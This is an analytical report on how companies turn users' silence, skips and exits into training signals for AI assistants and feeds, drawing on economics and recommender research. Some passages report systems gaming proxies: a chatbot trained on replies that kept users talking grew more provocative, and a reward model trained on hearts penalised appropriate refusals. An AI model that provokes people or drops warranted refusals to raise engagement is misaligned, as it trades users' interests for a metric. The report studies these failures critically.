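# User avoidance as a training signal for AI assistants

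## How a user's silence can become training data

Companies that run AI assistants, search engines and recommendation feeds record what people do with them and use the records to change how the systems behave. But users also scroll past videos, leave a chatbot's replies unanswered, or decide not to ask a question. This avoidance, meaning not doing something they could have done, leaves little or no trace in the records. Developers have to interpret any trace it does leave, and a model trained on a wrong interpretation will act on it.

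Suppose a woman who likes videos about restoring old furniture scrolls past one in her feed after a second. The log records an item number, a time and the fact that she moved on. The entry would be the same if she disliked the video, had got all she wanted from it last week, saw her bus arrive or noticed a colleague glancing at her screen. She might also have skipped a video she would have enjoyed because the last time she watched one, the feed showed her little else for days. Skipping it for that reason is strategic avoidance, which is avoidance meant to change how a system will treat the user later.

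A man asks a chatbot how to get a refund on a train ticket, reads the answer and closes the window. Researchers call this abandonment, which means ending a conversation or search session without a further action or comment, or good abandonment if the person left because the need was met. He may have got what he needed, or he may equally have found the answer useless and gone to the railway's own site, or been interrupted by a phone call. He may not have wanted to type the booking details that the next message would have required. Or he may know that the assistant remembers things and not want a complaint about trains to affect its suggestions for his next holiday. Clicks would not show whether he was satisfied either. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* that in AI search a click may lead to an unsatisfactory result, while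 no click may mean that the answer on the screen was enough.

The last case, in which someone types a question about a symptom and then deletes it, is the hardest to detect. Unless the app records drafts, the log shows at most that someone opened and closed the app. The user may have expected a poor answer, settled the question by writing it out, or been interrupted. She may also have feared that a stranger would read it, or wanted to keep the assistant from treating her as a patient from then on. Self-censorship means trimming, disguising or withholding a prompt because of who might see or use it, and companies sometimes ask for it. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed or used, so someone who deletes a health question may be following that instruction.

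### Why developers turn to behaviour

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement of an output, such as a thumbs-down or a rating. Implicit feedback is ordinary behaviour that a system interprets as a judgement, such as a skip, a rephrased question or an exit. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, give the example of a user who asks a chatbot to label the y-axis of a plot it has drawn. The user makes the request to get a better plot, but it also reveals that the first one fell short.

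If enough people rated enough answers, developers would have less reason to bother with the rest. They don't. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, sampled 40,000 sessions from a widely used Chinese assistant and counted 65 explicit dislikes, or 0.16%. The same sessions yielded 10,337 cases of users repeating a question and 4,773 of users rephrasing one, which makes more than 230 of these for every dislike. (Rules based on textual similarity flagged the repeats and rephrasings, and a language model then checked them, so the counts depend on what those tools took for dissatisfaction.)

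Other studies report numbers of the same order, though their denominators differ, so they are only roughly comparable. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. Of roughly 36,000 turns, about 200 (0.6%) received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and these ratings appeared in 2% of conversations. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) repeats a figure of 1–3% from earlier work, but that figure is the share of users who ever rate.

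Users rarely rate answers. Hong and colleagues note that rating does almost nothing to help with the task at hand, and Nam and colleagues say people lack the motivation to interrupt their work. A field experiment cited by Chang and colleagues suggests that frequent requests for ratings can lower satisfaction, so a company can't fix this by asking more often. The few people who do rate are also an unusual sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, found that about three quarters of the ratings in its samples from late 2024 were thumbs-up, and cautions that raters select themselves and may rate conversations unlike the typical one.

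Behaviour, by contrast, comes with every session, takes no extra effort to collect, and is informative. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse and eye movements of paid online workers while they read pairs of chatbot answers. A model that had only the text of the answers predicted which one a worker preferred 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the movements raised accuracy to 64%. That is a useful gain, but more than a third of the predictions were still wrong, in a setting where every worker had agreed to be recorded and had to read something. Chang and colleagues worry that companies might track such movements without consent, and a user who suspects this has another reason to hold back.

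### From a log entry to a changed model

Developers usually turn people's judgements into a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to increase a reward, a number derived from those judgements. In the standard version, paid annotators compare answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the annotators' preferences. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that any error in the reward model misguides every later step that depends on it.

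*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that covers the whole route, with ordinary users in place of annotators.

1. **An event enters the log.** A person using the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one.
2. **The event gets a label.** A reply with a heart becomes a 1. A reply without one becomes a 0.
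3. **The labels become a reward.** Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million labelled replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart.
4. **The reward changes the model.** The assistant wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, reward models for hearts, helpfulness and safety supplied the scores, and the developers updated the assistant on the selected candidates.

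In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness scores fell further than those of a version with a lighter weight. Other companies run a similar loop much faster. Cursor, which makes a code editor, takes about five hours to go from user behaviour to a new model, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

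Han and colleagues call the heart an implicit signal, although tapping one is about as deliberate as giving a thumbs-up. The team raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%, and the other 900,000 or so were labelled 0 only because nobody had tapped anything. If *p* is the reward model's estimated probability that a reply will get a heart, training minimises a penalty of −log *p* for a reply with a heart and −log(1 − *p*) for a reply without one. The second penalty shrinks only as *p* falls, so each reply without a heart pushes down the scores of similar replies.

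The reward model's score predicts hearts well. Across ten versions of the assistant, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta then observed. The score is harder to justify as a measure of whether people were content. Han and colleagues acknowledge that hearts are a proxy, and they offer some evidence for the choice. A heart rate ten percentage points higher on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. But hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to say goodbye. The man with the train ticket would have left a 0 however good the answer was. The reward model also tended to give appropriate refusals low scores, because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

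### What happens to an action nobody took

Labelling silence as negative, then, is something a large company has actually done. The reasoning behind it resembles what economists call revealed preference, the inference of what people want from what they choose among the available options. Wang and colleagues write down what is missing from it. Let *Y\** be 1 if the user liked the answer and 0 otherwise, and let *T* be 1 if the user is disposed to act on such an answer, say by copying it when it is good. What the log contains is

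*Y* = *Y\** × *T*.

If a user copied an answer (*Y* = 1), they must have liked it. An answer that nobody copied could be bad, or it could be good but given to someone who doesn't copy things, and the log records 0 in both cases.

How readily users act on a response also varies with the kind of conversation, which does more damage than a uniform reluctance would. In a hypothetical case, users like 70 out of 100 factual answers and 70 out of 100 chatty replies, but they copy 35 of the factual answers they like and only 2 of the chatty replies they like. A developer who counts everything uncopied as disliked will mislabel 35 good factual answers and 68 good chatty replies. The reward model will then learn that users dislike nearly all chatty replies, even though they liked them as often as factual answers.

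Developers can label a user's exit from a chat as negative in the same way. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used logs from BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta had released to the public. The researchers labeled each of the bot's messages 1 if the user replied and 0 if the user left, trained a classifier on those labels, and used it to choose among 20 candidate replies. Human judges liked the chosen replies no better than the original bot's, and the share containing something controversial rose from 17% to 24.5%. The team suggests this may be because provocation gets people to reply once more. An exit is a plausible sign of a bad reply when a chatbot is meant to keep a conversation going, but a poor one when a user asks about refunds and may leave because the question was answered.

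Other companies count the same exit as a success. Intercom sells a customer-service agent called Fin and bills for each conversation it resolves. If the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help, that counts as an "assumed resolution". Intercom uses this rule for billing and does not present it as a training label, but a developer who used it as one would be treating those silent departures as approval. If the customer never replies to a clarifying question, Fin's documentation lists the conversation as abandoned, not resolved. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) also holds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and adds that the company pays attention to whether people come back over the following days, weeks or months. That is sensible, but a return is also ambiguous and comes too late to show which answer led to it.

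Some researchers discard conversations in which the user never replies to the assistant's answer. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train models on follow-up messages, which are the messages users write after an assistant's answer. They began with about 20,000 real conversations, left out around 6,000 that had only one prompt and one response, and trained on the other 14,000. Nam and colleagues likewise left out the third of their conversations in which the developer wrote only once. Neither team had much choice, given its method. But dropping these conversations is harmless only if users who leave after one answer resemble those who stay. There is good reason to doubt that, since a user may leave because the answer was perfect or because they have given up.

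The deleted health question is never collected, so it can't be discarded later. It affects training only by leaving the data with fewer questions of that kind, mostly from people who did not mind asking.

### Who pays for a misreading

A wrong label hurts different people depending on which system learns from it. Developers may use many users' records to train one shared model for everyone. OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. An assistant may also adapt to one person by remembering what that person has told it or done. OpenAI has separate settings for these two uses, so a ChatGPT user can refuse one and allow the other. A conversation in ChatGPT's temporary mode is used for neither while it remains temporary.

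In a shared model, the effects of accidents mostly cancel out. Some users skip a video because their bus has arrived, but this happens during good and bad videos alike, so over millions of users it barely changes the ranking. Fear and embarrassment affect some topics more than others. If people with health worries tend to read one answer and leave without a word, and the developer labels exits as failures, training will push the model away from its current way of answering health questions, however good it was. This harms everyone who later asks such a question, including people who have never held anything back, and none of them can trace the change to its cause. More data of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake.

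When a personal assistant or feed misreads someone, that person bears the result. Data from millions of other users doesn't dilute the error, and a few skips in one evening may be most of the system's evidence. The woman who skipped the furniture video to keep her feed varied may find that the subject has disappeared from it. She might notice, and could then correct the error by searching for the videos or clearing her history. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends combining several signals, because intent is hard to discern from behaviour, and not basing recommendations on implicit feedback about private or sensitive topics. It also warns that implicit feedback is limited to what people can see and do in an app. Once the feed stops showing her restored furniture, she can no longer watch or skip it there, so the log will contain nothing to contradict the system's first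 guess.

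## Why not choosing something need not mean disliking it

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer demand without utility, which most of his colleagues thought nobody could measure. He started from choices, which anyone can observe. If a person takes *x* when she could have had *y*, then *x* is "revealed preferred" to *y*. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, a consistent person will not take *y* on another occasion when *x* is available. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how later economists built on this idea. They developed methods for constructing a utility function, which assigns a number to each option, from a finite record of choices and using it to predict new choices. Recommendation feeds use clicks in much the same way to predict what people will choose.

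The rule implies only that a person ranks *y* below what they chose. A diner who orders the soup may love the salad too. When the woman from the earlier example scrolls past a video about restoring furniture, the alternative is whatever she expects to come next, so her skip shows at most that she ranks the video below that. Inferring that she dislikes it requires a zero point between liking and disliking, which choices between items don't provide unless "nothing" is one of the options.

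Even the modest conclusion holds only if the observer knows which options the person had and what she believed about them, and if her ranking stays the same from one occasion to the next. According to *Debiasing or regularisation*, welfare economists long took the last condition for granted. They assumed that people could rank every pair of outcomes, ranked them consistently in every setting, and revealed the ranking in their choices. Behavioural research has since found systematic exceptions. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* lists missing information, limited attention, inertia and present bias (giving too much weight to the present) among the reasons people choose badly. Inertia and inattention matter especially for avoidance, because someone who hasn't noticed a choice will usually do nothing.

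Under an opt-out rule for organ donation, the state counts people as donors unless they object. One explanation in *Nudging to donate organs* for why people keep the default is that they take it to be an expert recommendation. They may have no settled preference and follow the advice, or they may want whatever the experts want. If that explanation is right, the same people would have stayed off the register under an opt-in rule, so their inaction doesn't show a fixed wish either way. The same could be true of a chatbot user who has never changed the setting that lets the company train on her conversations.

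### The last apple

Amartya Sen's best-known counterexample involves no inattention and no mistake. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, reproduce it from Sen's presidential address to the Econometric Society. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket (*y*) or take nothing (*x*). She takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. Had the basket held a second apple (*z*), she would have taken *y*. If *C* stands for what she chooses from a set of options, then

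*C*({*x*, *y*}) = {*x*}

*C*({*x*, *y*, *z*}) = {*y*}

In the first case she reveals a preference for nothing over the apple, and in the second she reveals the reverse. The weak axiom rules out this pair, as does a simpler requirement called condition α, or contraction consistency. Under this condition, someone who chooses an option from a large set should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. The guest violates it because she chooses *y* from three options but not after *z* is removed.

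Nobody at the table would think that she dislikes apples or is confused. She would like an apple in both cases, but when only one is left, she cares more about her manners. A host who saw only that case might stop buying apples. If he saw both, her choices would seem contradictory, and he couldn't learn the rule she was following from those choices alone. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

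In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option changes what the guest believes about the host. Similarly, a chatbot user who is about to ask about a rash might close the app when she sees an offer to save the answer to her "health profile". She has learned something about what the company collects, and her leaving has nothing to do with how good the answer would have been.

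Bossert and Suzumura address this by adding a list of forbidden choices to the theory. Each entry consists of a set of options and an item that a norm prohibits taking from that set. A choice then reveals a preference only over the items that the person was permitted to take. For the guest, the list has one entry, which forbids taking *y* from {*x*, *y*}. Her refusal of the last apple now reveals nothing about whether she likes apples, because she had no other permitted option. Her choice when there were two still reveals that she prefers an apple to nothing. These conclusions are right, but they depend on someone having supplied the norm. An analyst who wrote the list after seeing the choices could forbid everything the person didn't choose, and so make any behaviour fit the theory.

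### Mistaken beliefs and hidden preferences

Besides norms, an observer has to know the chooser's beliefs. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues that choices don't reveal preferences without this knowledge, and his paper *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) recommends abandoning the notion of revealed preference altogether. Beck illustrates the problem with Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that she likes wasabi would predict her next meal badly.

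Sam may leave a bowl of avocado cream she would like untouched because she thinks it is wasabi. Similarly, someone who never asks a chatbot about tax may have no tax questions, or may expect wrong answers. If the assistant has improved since she last tried it, her avoidance reflects her opinion of the old version. A developer can't infer her beliefs from this behaviour without already knowing her preferences.

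People may also hide what they want. Sen argued in 1973 that the word "revealed" presupposes something in the person's mind for the behaviour to reveal, so economists had not escaped mental states. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* extends this argument, concluding that whether behaviour expresses the underlying preference is an empirical question, because the person may be acting for covert, strategic reasons, and one of her preferences may be to conceal the others.

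The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's private preferences under social pressure. A person who skips a video she wants to watch because a colleague can see her screen is doing this on a small scale. Someone alone with her phone may do it too if she thinks the company, or a stranger working for it, is watching. In both cases, the log records the preference she showed to others.

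### The economists' defence

Economists have good reasons to trust people's choices more than their words as evidence of what they like. It is easy to say in a survey that you love long documentaries, but watching one takes an evening. People also flatter themselves in surveys, and they are less likely to do so when they have to give something up for it.

This argument is stronger for purchases than for most avoidance, because avoiding something usually takes little effort. A user can skip a video with one swipe, and leaving a chat takes less effort than replying. Avoidance sometimes requires a sacrifice, as when the guest gives up an apple she wants. We can then infer that she had a substantial reason, but not what it was.

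A second defence is that Sen described the options too crudely. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, so a guest can consistently decline the first and accept the second. *Revealed Preference and External Reference* (Dowding, 2002) grants Sen that an observer must look beyond the choices to the person's motivations and surroundings, but still defends the standard theory. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, whose work Beck discusses, gives the example of a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her ranking of "coffee" and "tea" looks unstable, but it becomes stable once the options are described as "coffee on a relaxed day", "tea before a meeting" and so on.

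If options could be described in unlimited detail, the theory would be empty, because no two situations are exactly alike and every choice could count as the first of its kind. Thoma's rule guards against this by limiting what goes into the description. The description should fit what the person believes about her options, and it should include a feature she perceives if thinking it absent would change her choice. Critics reply that economists who follow the rule need evidence about beliefs, so they can no longer claim to work from choices alone.

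I think the richer description successfully defends the guest's rationality, but it is much less useful to a developer working from a log.

Beck imagines an observer who sees the woman only on days without a meeting. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits everything the observer has seen, but it wrongly predicts her choice on the first day she has a meeting.

A feed's developer is often in the observer's position. A user who skips a video might be declining to watch it alone, to watch it while a colleague looks on, or to watch it when that will change what the feed shows next. If her choice depends on which of these she faces, but the log gives them all the same item number, the developer gets an average over situations he can't separate. A company can recover some of the missing detail by recording the time of day, or how many furniture videos it showed that week, and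 checking whether skips vary with them. But it can't record a rule of politeness or a fear of being seen unless the user mentions it.

### How a machine makes the inference

Developers who infer preferences from behaviour rarely demand perfect consistency. They commonly use a formula that makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

The probability of choosing an option is its exp(β × value) divided by the sum of exp(β × value) over all the available options. The number β measures how closely the person's choices follow value. When β is 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. If watching a video is worth 2 to her and moving on is worth 1, she watches 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. A learning program works in the opposite direction, starting with the choices and searching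 for values that make them likely.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the formula to behaviour that doesn't look like a choice, including doing nothing. The designer has to specify the options the person was implicitly choosing from, and a "grounding", which translates each option into something the robot would do. For example, someone watching a robot can switch it off, which translates into the robot staying where it is, or leave it alone, which translates into the robot carrying on. Under the formula, leaving it alone is evidence that she would rather it carried on than stopped.

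Jeon and colleagues also discuss a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have presumably kept off it on purpose, and the robot should too. This inference is sound, but it only covers where to walk, not whether people dislike the carpet. They may keep off it because they are fond of it.

According to the paper, a designer who guesses the implicit options wrongly may infer the wrong values. When the user is silent, the designer can make the same kind of mistake about every term in the formula.

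- **The options.** Suppose a chatbot user has never noticed the thumbs-down button. Doing nothing is then her only option, and the formula gives it a probability of exactly 1 however good or bad the answer was. Her silence carries no information. A developer who assumes that she knew about the button will count it as mild approval.
- **The consequences.** Suppose watching the furniture video is worth 2 to a user and moving on is worth 1, but a colleague is looking and the embarrassment would cost her 2. Watching is now worth 0 overall, and with β at 1 she watches only 27% of the time. A developer who leaves out the colleague will conclude that the video itself is worth 0 to her.
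- **The value of β.** When there are two options, the rate at which someone skips reveals only β multiplied by the difference in value. A distracted user with a strong preference (β = 0.5, difference 2) and an attentive user with a weak one (β = 2, difference 0.5) skip equally often.

More data of the same kind would measure the skip rate more precisely without settling any of these.

The kinds of feedback a person chooses not to give can be informative too. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person supervising an agent that had to reach a goal without crossing lava. The person could correct the agent's route or switch it off. In one layout every available correction led through lava, so a sensible supervisor would switch the agent off. A learner that took account of the rejected corrections became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the decision to switch the agent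 off. In another layout a correction was the better choice, and the supervisor's decision not to switch the agent off was extra evidence that reaching the goal mattered.

The gain depended on the simulated person choosing deliberately between the two kinds of feedback. When she chose at random but the learner assumed she had deliberated, its estimates went badly wrong. When she deliberated at least moderately, misjudging how much she deliberated did little harm. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to drop the assumption for people who show little sign of deliberating. The assumption seems unsuited to chatbot users, who press thumbs-down so rarely that it is hard to believe they considered the button and decided against it every other time.

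### Staying away from what tempts you

So far, the danger has been mistaking avoidance for dislike when people would have enjoyed what they avoided. The opposite can also happen, when someone's clicks suggest that she wants more of something but her avoidance is the better guide.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly emptied. The guest may love chips, or he may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who judges by how much the guest has eaten will refill the bowl either way.

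Their model divides a user into two selves. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. "System 2" looks ahead, and it decides whether to visit the platform at all. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
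- *p* is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 is getting something out of the content. This lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net value of *v* − *W*. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for *p*/(1 − *p*) further items on average, and each one costs the user *W*. The expected value of a visit is therefore

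(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

and its expected length is

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the first quantity is negative, the user doesn't visit, and the length is zero.

For the user in this example, an item is worth 2, her time elsewhere is worth 1, and *q* is 0.75, so she wants four items per visit. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

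| Moreishness (*p*) | Unwanted items per visit | Session length | Value of a visit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9, if she came | 0 (she stays away) | −5, if she came |

Her sessions double in length while their value to her falls to zero, and then she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with a value of zero. A company that measured success by session length would see steady improvement until she left.

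A second user stays away because he finds the content dull. An item is worth 0.5 to him, his time is worth 1, as hers is, and nothing hooks him. On any given day, the two users leave the same empty record. But she values the content at twice what her time is worth elsewhere and would come back if she could stop after four items, while he needs better content. A developer who used her old sessions as a guide would end up adding more of what drove her away.

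In this model, staying away reveals a considered preference about the whole visit, including the part she can't control, and not about the individual items. That gives some support to OpenAI's practice of watching whether people return, since system 2 decides whether to return, whereas system 1 can prolong a session. But a return shows only that the user expected the visit to be worth something. In the table, she keeps coming back while the value of each visit falls from 4 to 1.

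Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at several kinds of behaviour together. Long sessions combined with a shrinking number of visitors point to moreish content. So does a rise in the number of users who add break reminders to their feeds while the company optimises for engagement. A company could also ask people how much time they had wanted to spend and compare their answers with how much they did spend. Such a survey would miss people who stay away altogether, since they have no unwanted time to report, and its results may improve as the worst-affected users leave.

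Kleinberg and colleagues don't fit their theoretical model to data from a real platform. They also assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, and that she can accurately predict what a visit will be worth. People misjudge this. Someone may stay away because she feels guilty about a harmless pleasure, or because she remembers one bad evening and overestimates how long she would stay. Her absence would look the same as that of the user who knows she can't stop.

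## Models of users who plan ahead

The user who gave up her feed because she couldn't stop scrolling was predicting her own behaviour. Users can also try to predict what the feed will do, like the woman who skipped a furniture video to keep her feed varied. Developers usually ignore this possibility and rely on the exogeneity assumption, that a user's reaction depends on the item shown and not on the algorithm that chose it. If that is right, a user who skips a video under one algorithm would skip it under any other, so the skip is evidence about the video.

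Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe a naive user, who fits this assumption, and a strategic user, who breaks it. At each step *t*, the platform shows an item *Z*ₜ and the user responds with some behaviour *B*ₜ, such as watching for fifty seconds or scrolling on. She gets a payoff *U*(*B*ₜ, *Z*ₜ). The naive user does whatever pays most at that moment:

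choose *B*ₜ to maximise *U*(*B*ₜ, *Z*ₜ)

The strategic user settles on a policy π, which is a rule for responding to any item. She picks the policy with the highest expected total over all *T* steps:

choose π to maximise E[Σ *U*(*B*ₜ, *Z*ₜ)], summed from *t* = 1 to *T*

To calculate that expected total (E), the strategic user needs a belief, which may be false, about how the algorithm uses her past behaviour to choose the next item. The naive user's formula includes neither a belief about the algorithm nor the number of steps. When *T* is 1, the strategic user has no later steps to consider and behaves like the naive one. Researchers can therefore look for strategic users by changing what people believe about the algorithm or how long they expect to use it. Cen and colleagues did both in an experiment with a music player.

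A user's belief about what the platform measures also determines what she avoids. Suppose she enjoys a cat video but doesn't want a feed full of them. She will cut the video short if she thinks the platform measures viewing time, but watch to the end and withhold the like if she thinks it counts only likes. The logs will differ even though she enjoys the video equally in both cases.

### What one click costs

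Cen and colleagues use a cat video as their example but put no numbers on it. Suppose that watching one is worth 1 to a user now and skipping it is worth 0. She believes that if she clicks, 80% of the later slots in her feed will show cats, which will be worth only 0.2 each because she'll soon have had enough of them. Every other slot is worth 0.5. A later slot is then worth 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26 on average if she clicks, and 0.5 if she doesn't. With ten later slots, the totals are:

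clicking: 1 + 10 × 0.26 = 3.6

skipping: 0 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.0

A naive user clicks because clicking gives her an immediate payoff of 1 and skipping gives her 0. A strategic user also considers that clicking lowers her payoff by 0.24 in every later slot, so she skips when there are at least five later slots, because the total loss then exceeds the immediate gain.

Real people don't calculate this exactly, so we can put the totals into the exponential choice formula from the previous section, with β = 1. Clicking is worth 1.4 less than skipping, so she clicks about 20% of the time. A system that assumes she is naive will explain the few clicks by the value of the video itself, which it will estimate at −1.4 when the true value is +1.

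The error grows with the number of later slots she takes into account:

| Later slots she considers | How often she clicks | Value the system infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | +1.0 |
| 4 | 51% | about 0 |
| 5 | 45% | −0.2 |
| 10 | 20% | −1.4 |
| 20 | 2% | −3.8 |

The further ahead she plans, the more she seems to dislike cat videos. A developer who knew that she was considering ten slots and expected to lose 0.24 in each could add 2.4 back to the estimate of her preference. But the log contains neither number, and a naive user who values the video at −1.4 would click just as often.

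The mistake may not harm her in the short run. She wanted a feed with few cat videos, and a system that infers she dislikes them will give her one.

### Good recommendations from misleading data

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) show in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* that this kind of misunderstanding can benefit the platform too. In their model, the platform first commits to an algorithm and a set of user types it can recognise. The user then decides how to behave, and the platform uses her behaviour to update its beliefs about her.

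The main example is a film site that sorts users into three types: people who click only on horror, people who click only on comedy, and people who click on anything. It shows horror types 99% horror, comedy types 99% comedy, and everyone else an even mix. One user enjoys four out of five horror films and one out of five comedies. If she clicks on everything she enjoys, her first click on a comedy rules her out as a horror type, so she gets the even mix and enjoys half of what she sees. If she ignores all comedies, including the ones she would enjoy, the site classifies her as a horror type, and she enjoys about 80%.

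The site earns 1 for every click, so its payoff also rises from 0.5 to about 0.8 per recommendation. Her choices make up for the site's crude categories. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic behaviour helps the platform in this way when its interests and the user's are sufficiently aligned. That guarantee does not extend to a platform that profits from time its users regret spending there.

Cen and colleagues prove that the film site can expect to lose clicks from a change that would in fact bring it more. Suppose the site considers pushing toxic films down its rankings, and these include many of the horror films she likes. Its records contain no comedy clicks from her, so it predicts that she will click less. But under the new algorithm she might be better off as a comedy type, and start clicking on the comedies she used to ignore.

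The same thing can happen with the cat video. Suppose the developer changes the algorithm so that a click fills only 20% of later slots with cats, and the user knows it. Clicking is now worth 1 + 10 × (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 5.4, against 5.0 for skipping. She clicks 60% of the time, compared with the 20% predicted based on the old records, even though her taste in videos hasn't changed.

A more general theorem in the paper shows that a tiny change to the algorithm can make the platform's prediction almost as wrong as possible, even if the platform's models can fit nearly any behaviour. With naive users, but not with users who plan ahead, such models can predict the effect of a change as precisely as the platform likes. The theorem proves that bad cases exist, not how common they are. Still, it is a reason to distrust old logs when testing a new algorithm, which is one of the main things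 companies use them for.

More accurate models of users can also make outcomes worse. The horror fan gets a good feed because the site misclassifies her in a way that benefits her. If its developers add a fourth type that matches her odd clicking more closely but has a worse feed, she has to distort her behaviour further or accept worse films. Cen and colleagues prove that such an addition can leave the platform worse off as well.

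A platform can't easily stop users from adjusting to what it measures by switching to behavior they control less deliberately. If people are careful about which posts they like, a company might track how long they pause on each one. Once users hear about this, they can start being careful about their pauses too.

Another idea is for the system to react more slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies people who value each future step at a fraction γ of the one before. If a system waits *D* steps before using a response, such a person will never give up more than γ^*D*/(1 − γ) now to influence it. When γ is 0.9 and the delay is fifty steps, this limit is about 0.05, far less than the 1 our user gives up by skipping the cat video. She would therefore click on it, but the feed would take fifty items to respond to anything,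 including honest dislike.

Cen and colleagues doubt that delays would work, because they think users reason abstractly about what a platform will do with their data and pay little attention to when it will happen. Their model therefore counts only the long-run payoff, however late it comes. I find this closer to how someone thinks when she skips a video to avoid "ruining" her feed, but neither paper tests this psychological assumption.

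They propose removing the reason for strategic behaviour. They call a platform trustworthy if a user gains nothing by being strategic and a naive user can expect at least some minimum payoff. The minimum matters because a site that recommended only videos everyone hates would also give users no reason to be strategic. They recommend letting people choose among several algorithms, since someone who wants serious videos on some days and junk on others might otherwise use the platform for only one of these moods, or keep two accounts. They also recommend making feedback easy to give, so that a user can correct the platform without distorting everything else she does. Judging by the rating figures earlier in this report, ease alone may not get many people to give feedback.

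### Avoiding what everyone likes

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, ask who has the most to gain from holding back. They treat viewing as a signalling game, in which one side knows something (here, the user's tastes) and the other has to infer it from what that side does. The game has three phases:

1. The platform commits to a rule that turns a viewing record into recommendations.
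2. During a "cold start", when the platform knows little about a new user, it shows her a variety of items and she decides which kinds to watch.
3. The platform applies its rule to her record and recommends one kind of content from then on.

The platform wants exactly what the user wants, so nothing that goes wrong comes from a conflict of interest.

The paper's main example has two groups of users and three kinds of content. Say the majority likes football, the minority likes folk music, and both groups like dog videos, which are the mainstream content. The platform recommends folk music to anyone who has watched some folk music or has watched neither football nor dog videos. It recommends football to everyone else.

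A folk-music fan would enjoy the dog videos in the cold start, but watching them is risky. Partly by luck, her record may contain a dog video and no folk music, and the platform would then classify her as a football fan. In the paper's set-up, each kind of content makes up a third of the cold start and the future counts twice as much as the present. If we round "nearly always likes" up to "always", the dog videos are worth 0.33 to her. Watching them carries a 20% chance of being misclassified, which would lose her 2, so the expected loss is 0.41 and she does better to skip them all.

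The folk-music fan's caution and the platform's rule reinforce each other. Folk-music fans skip dog videos, so anyone who watches one is almost certainly a football fan. Because the platform has learned this, folk-music fans have to keep skipping dog videos, while football fans can watch whatever they like.

Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users will watch items of the kind their group favours, even ones they don't enjoy, to make their tastes unmistakable. (Under the rule above, skipping the dogs is already enough to be recognised, so this distortion depends more on the details.) The platform then gets an exaggerated picture of the group's tastes. The paper proves that, with two groups, each member would do at least as well if the others in her group simply watched what they liked, but she can't bring that about by doing so herself.

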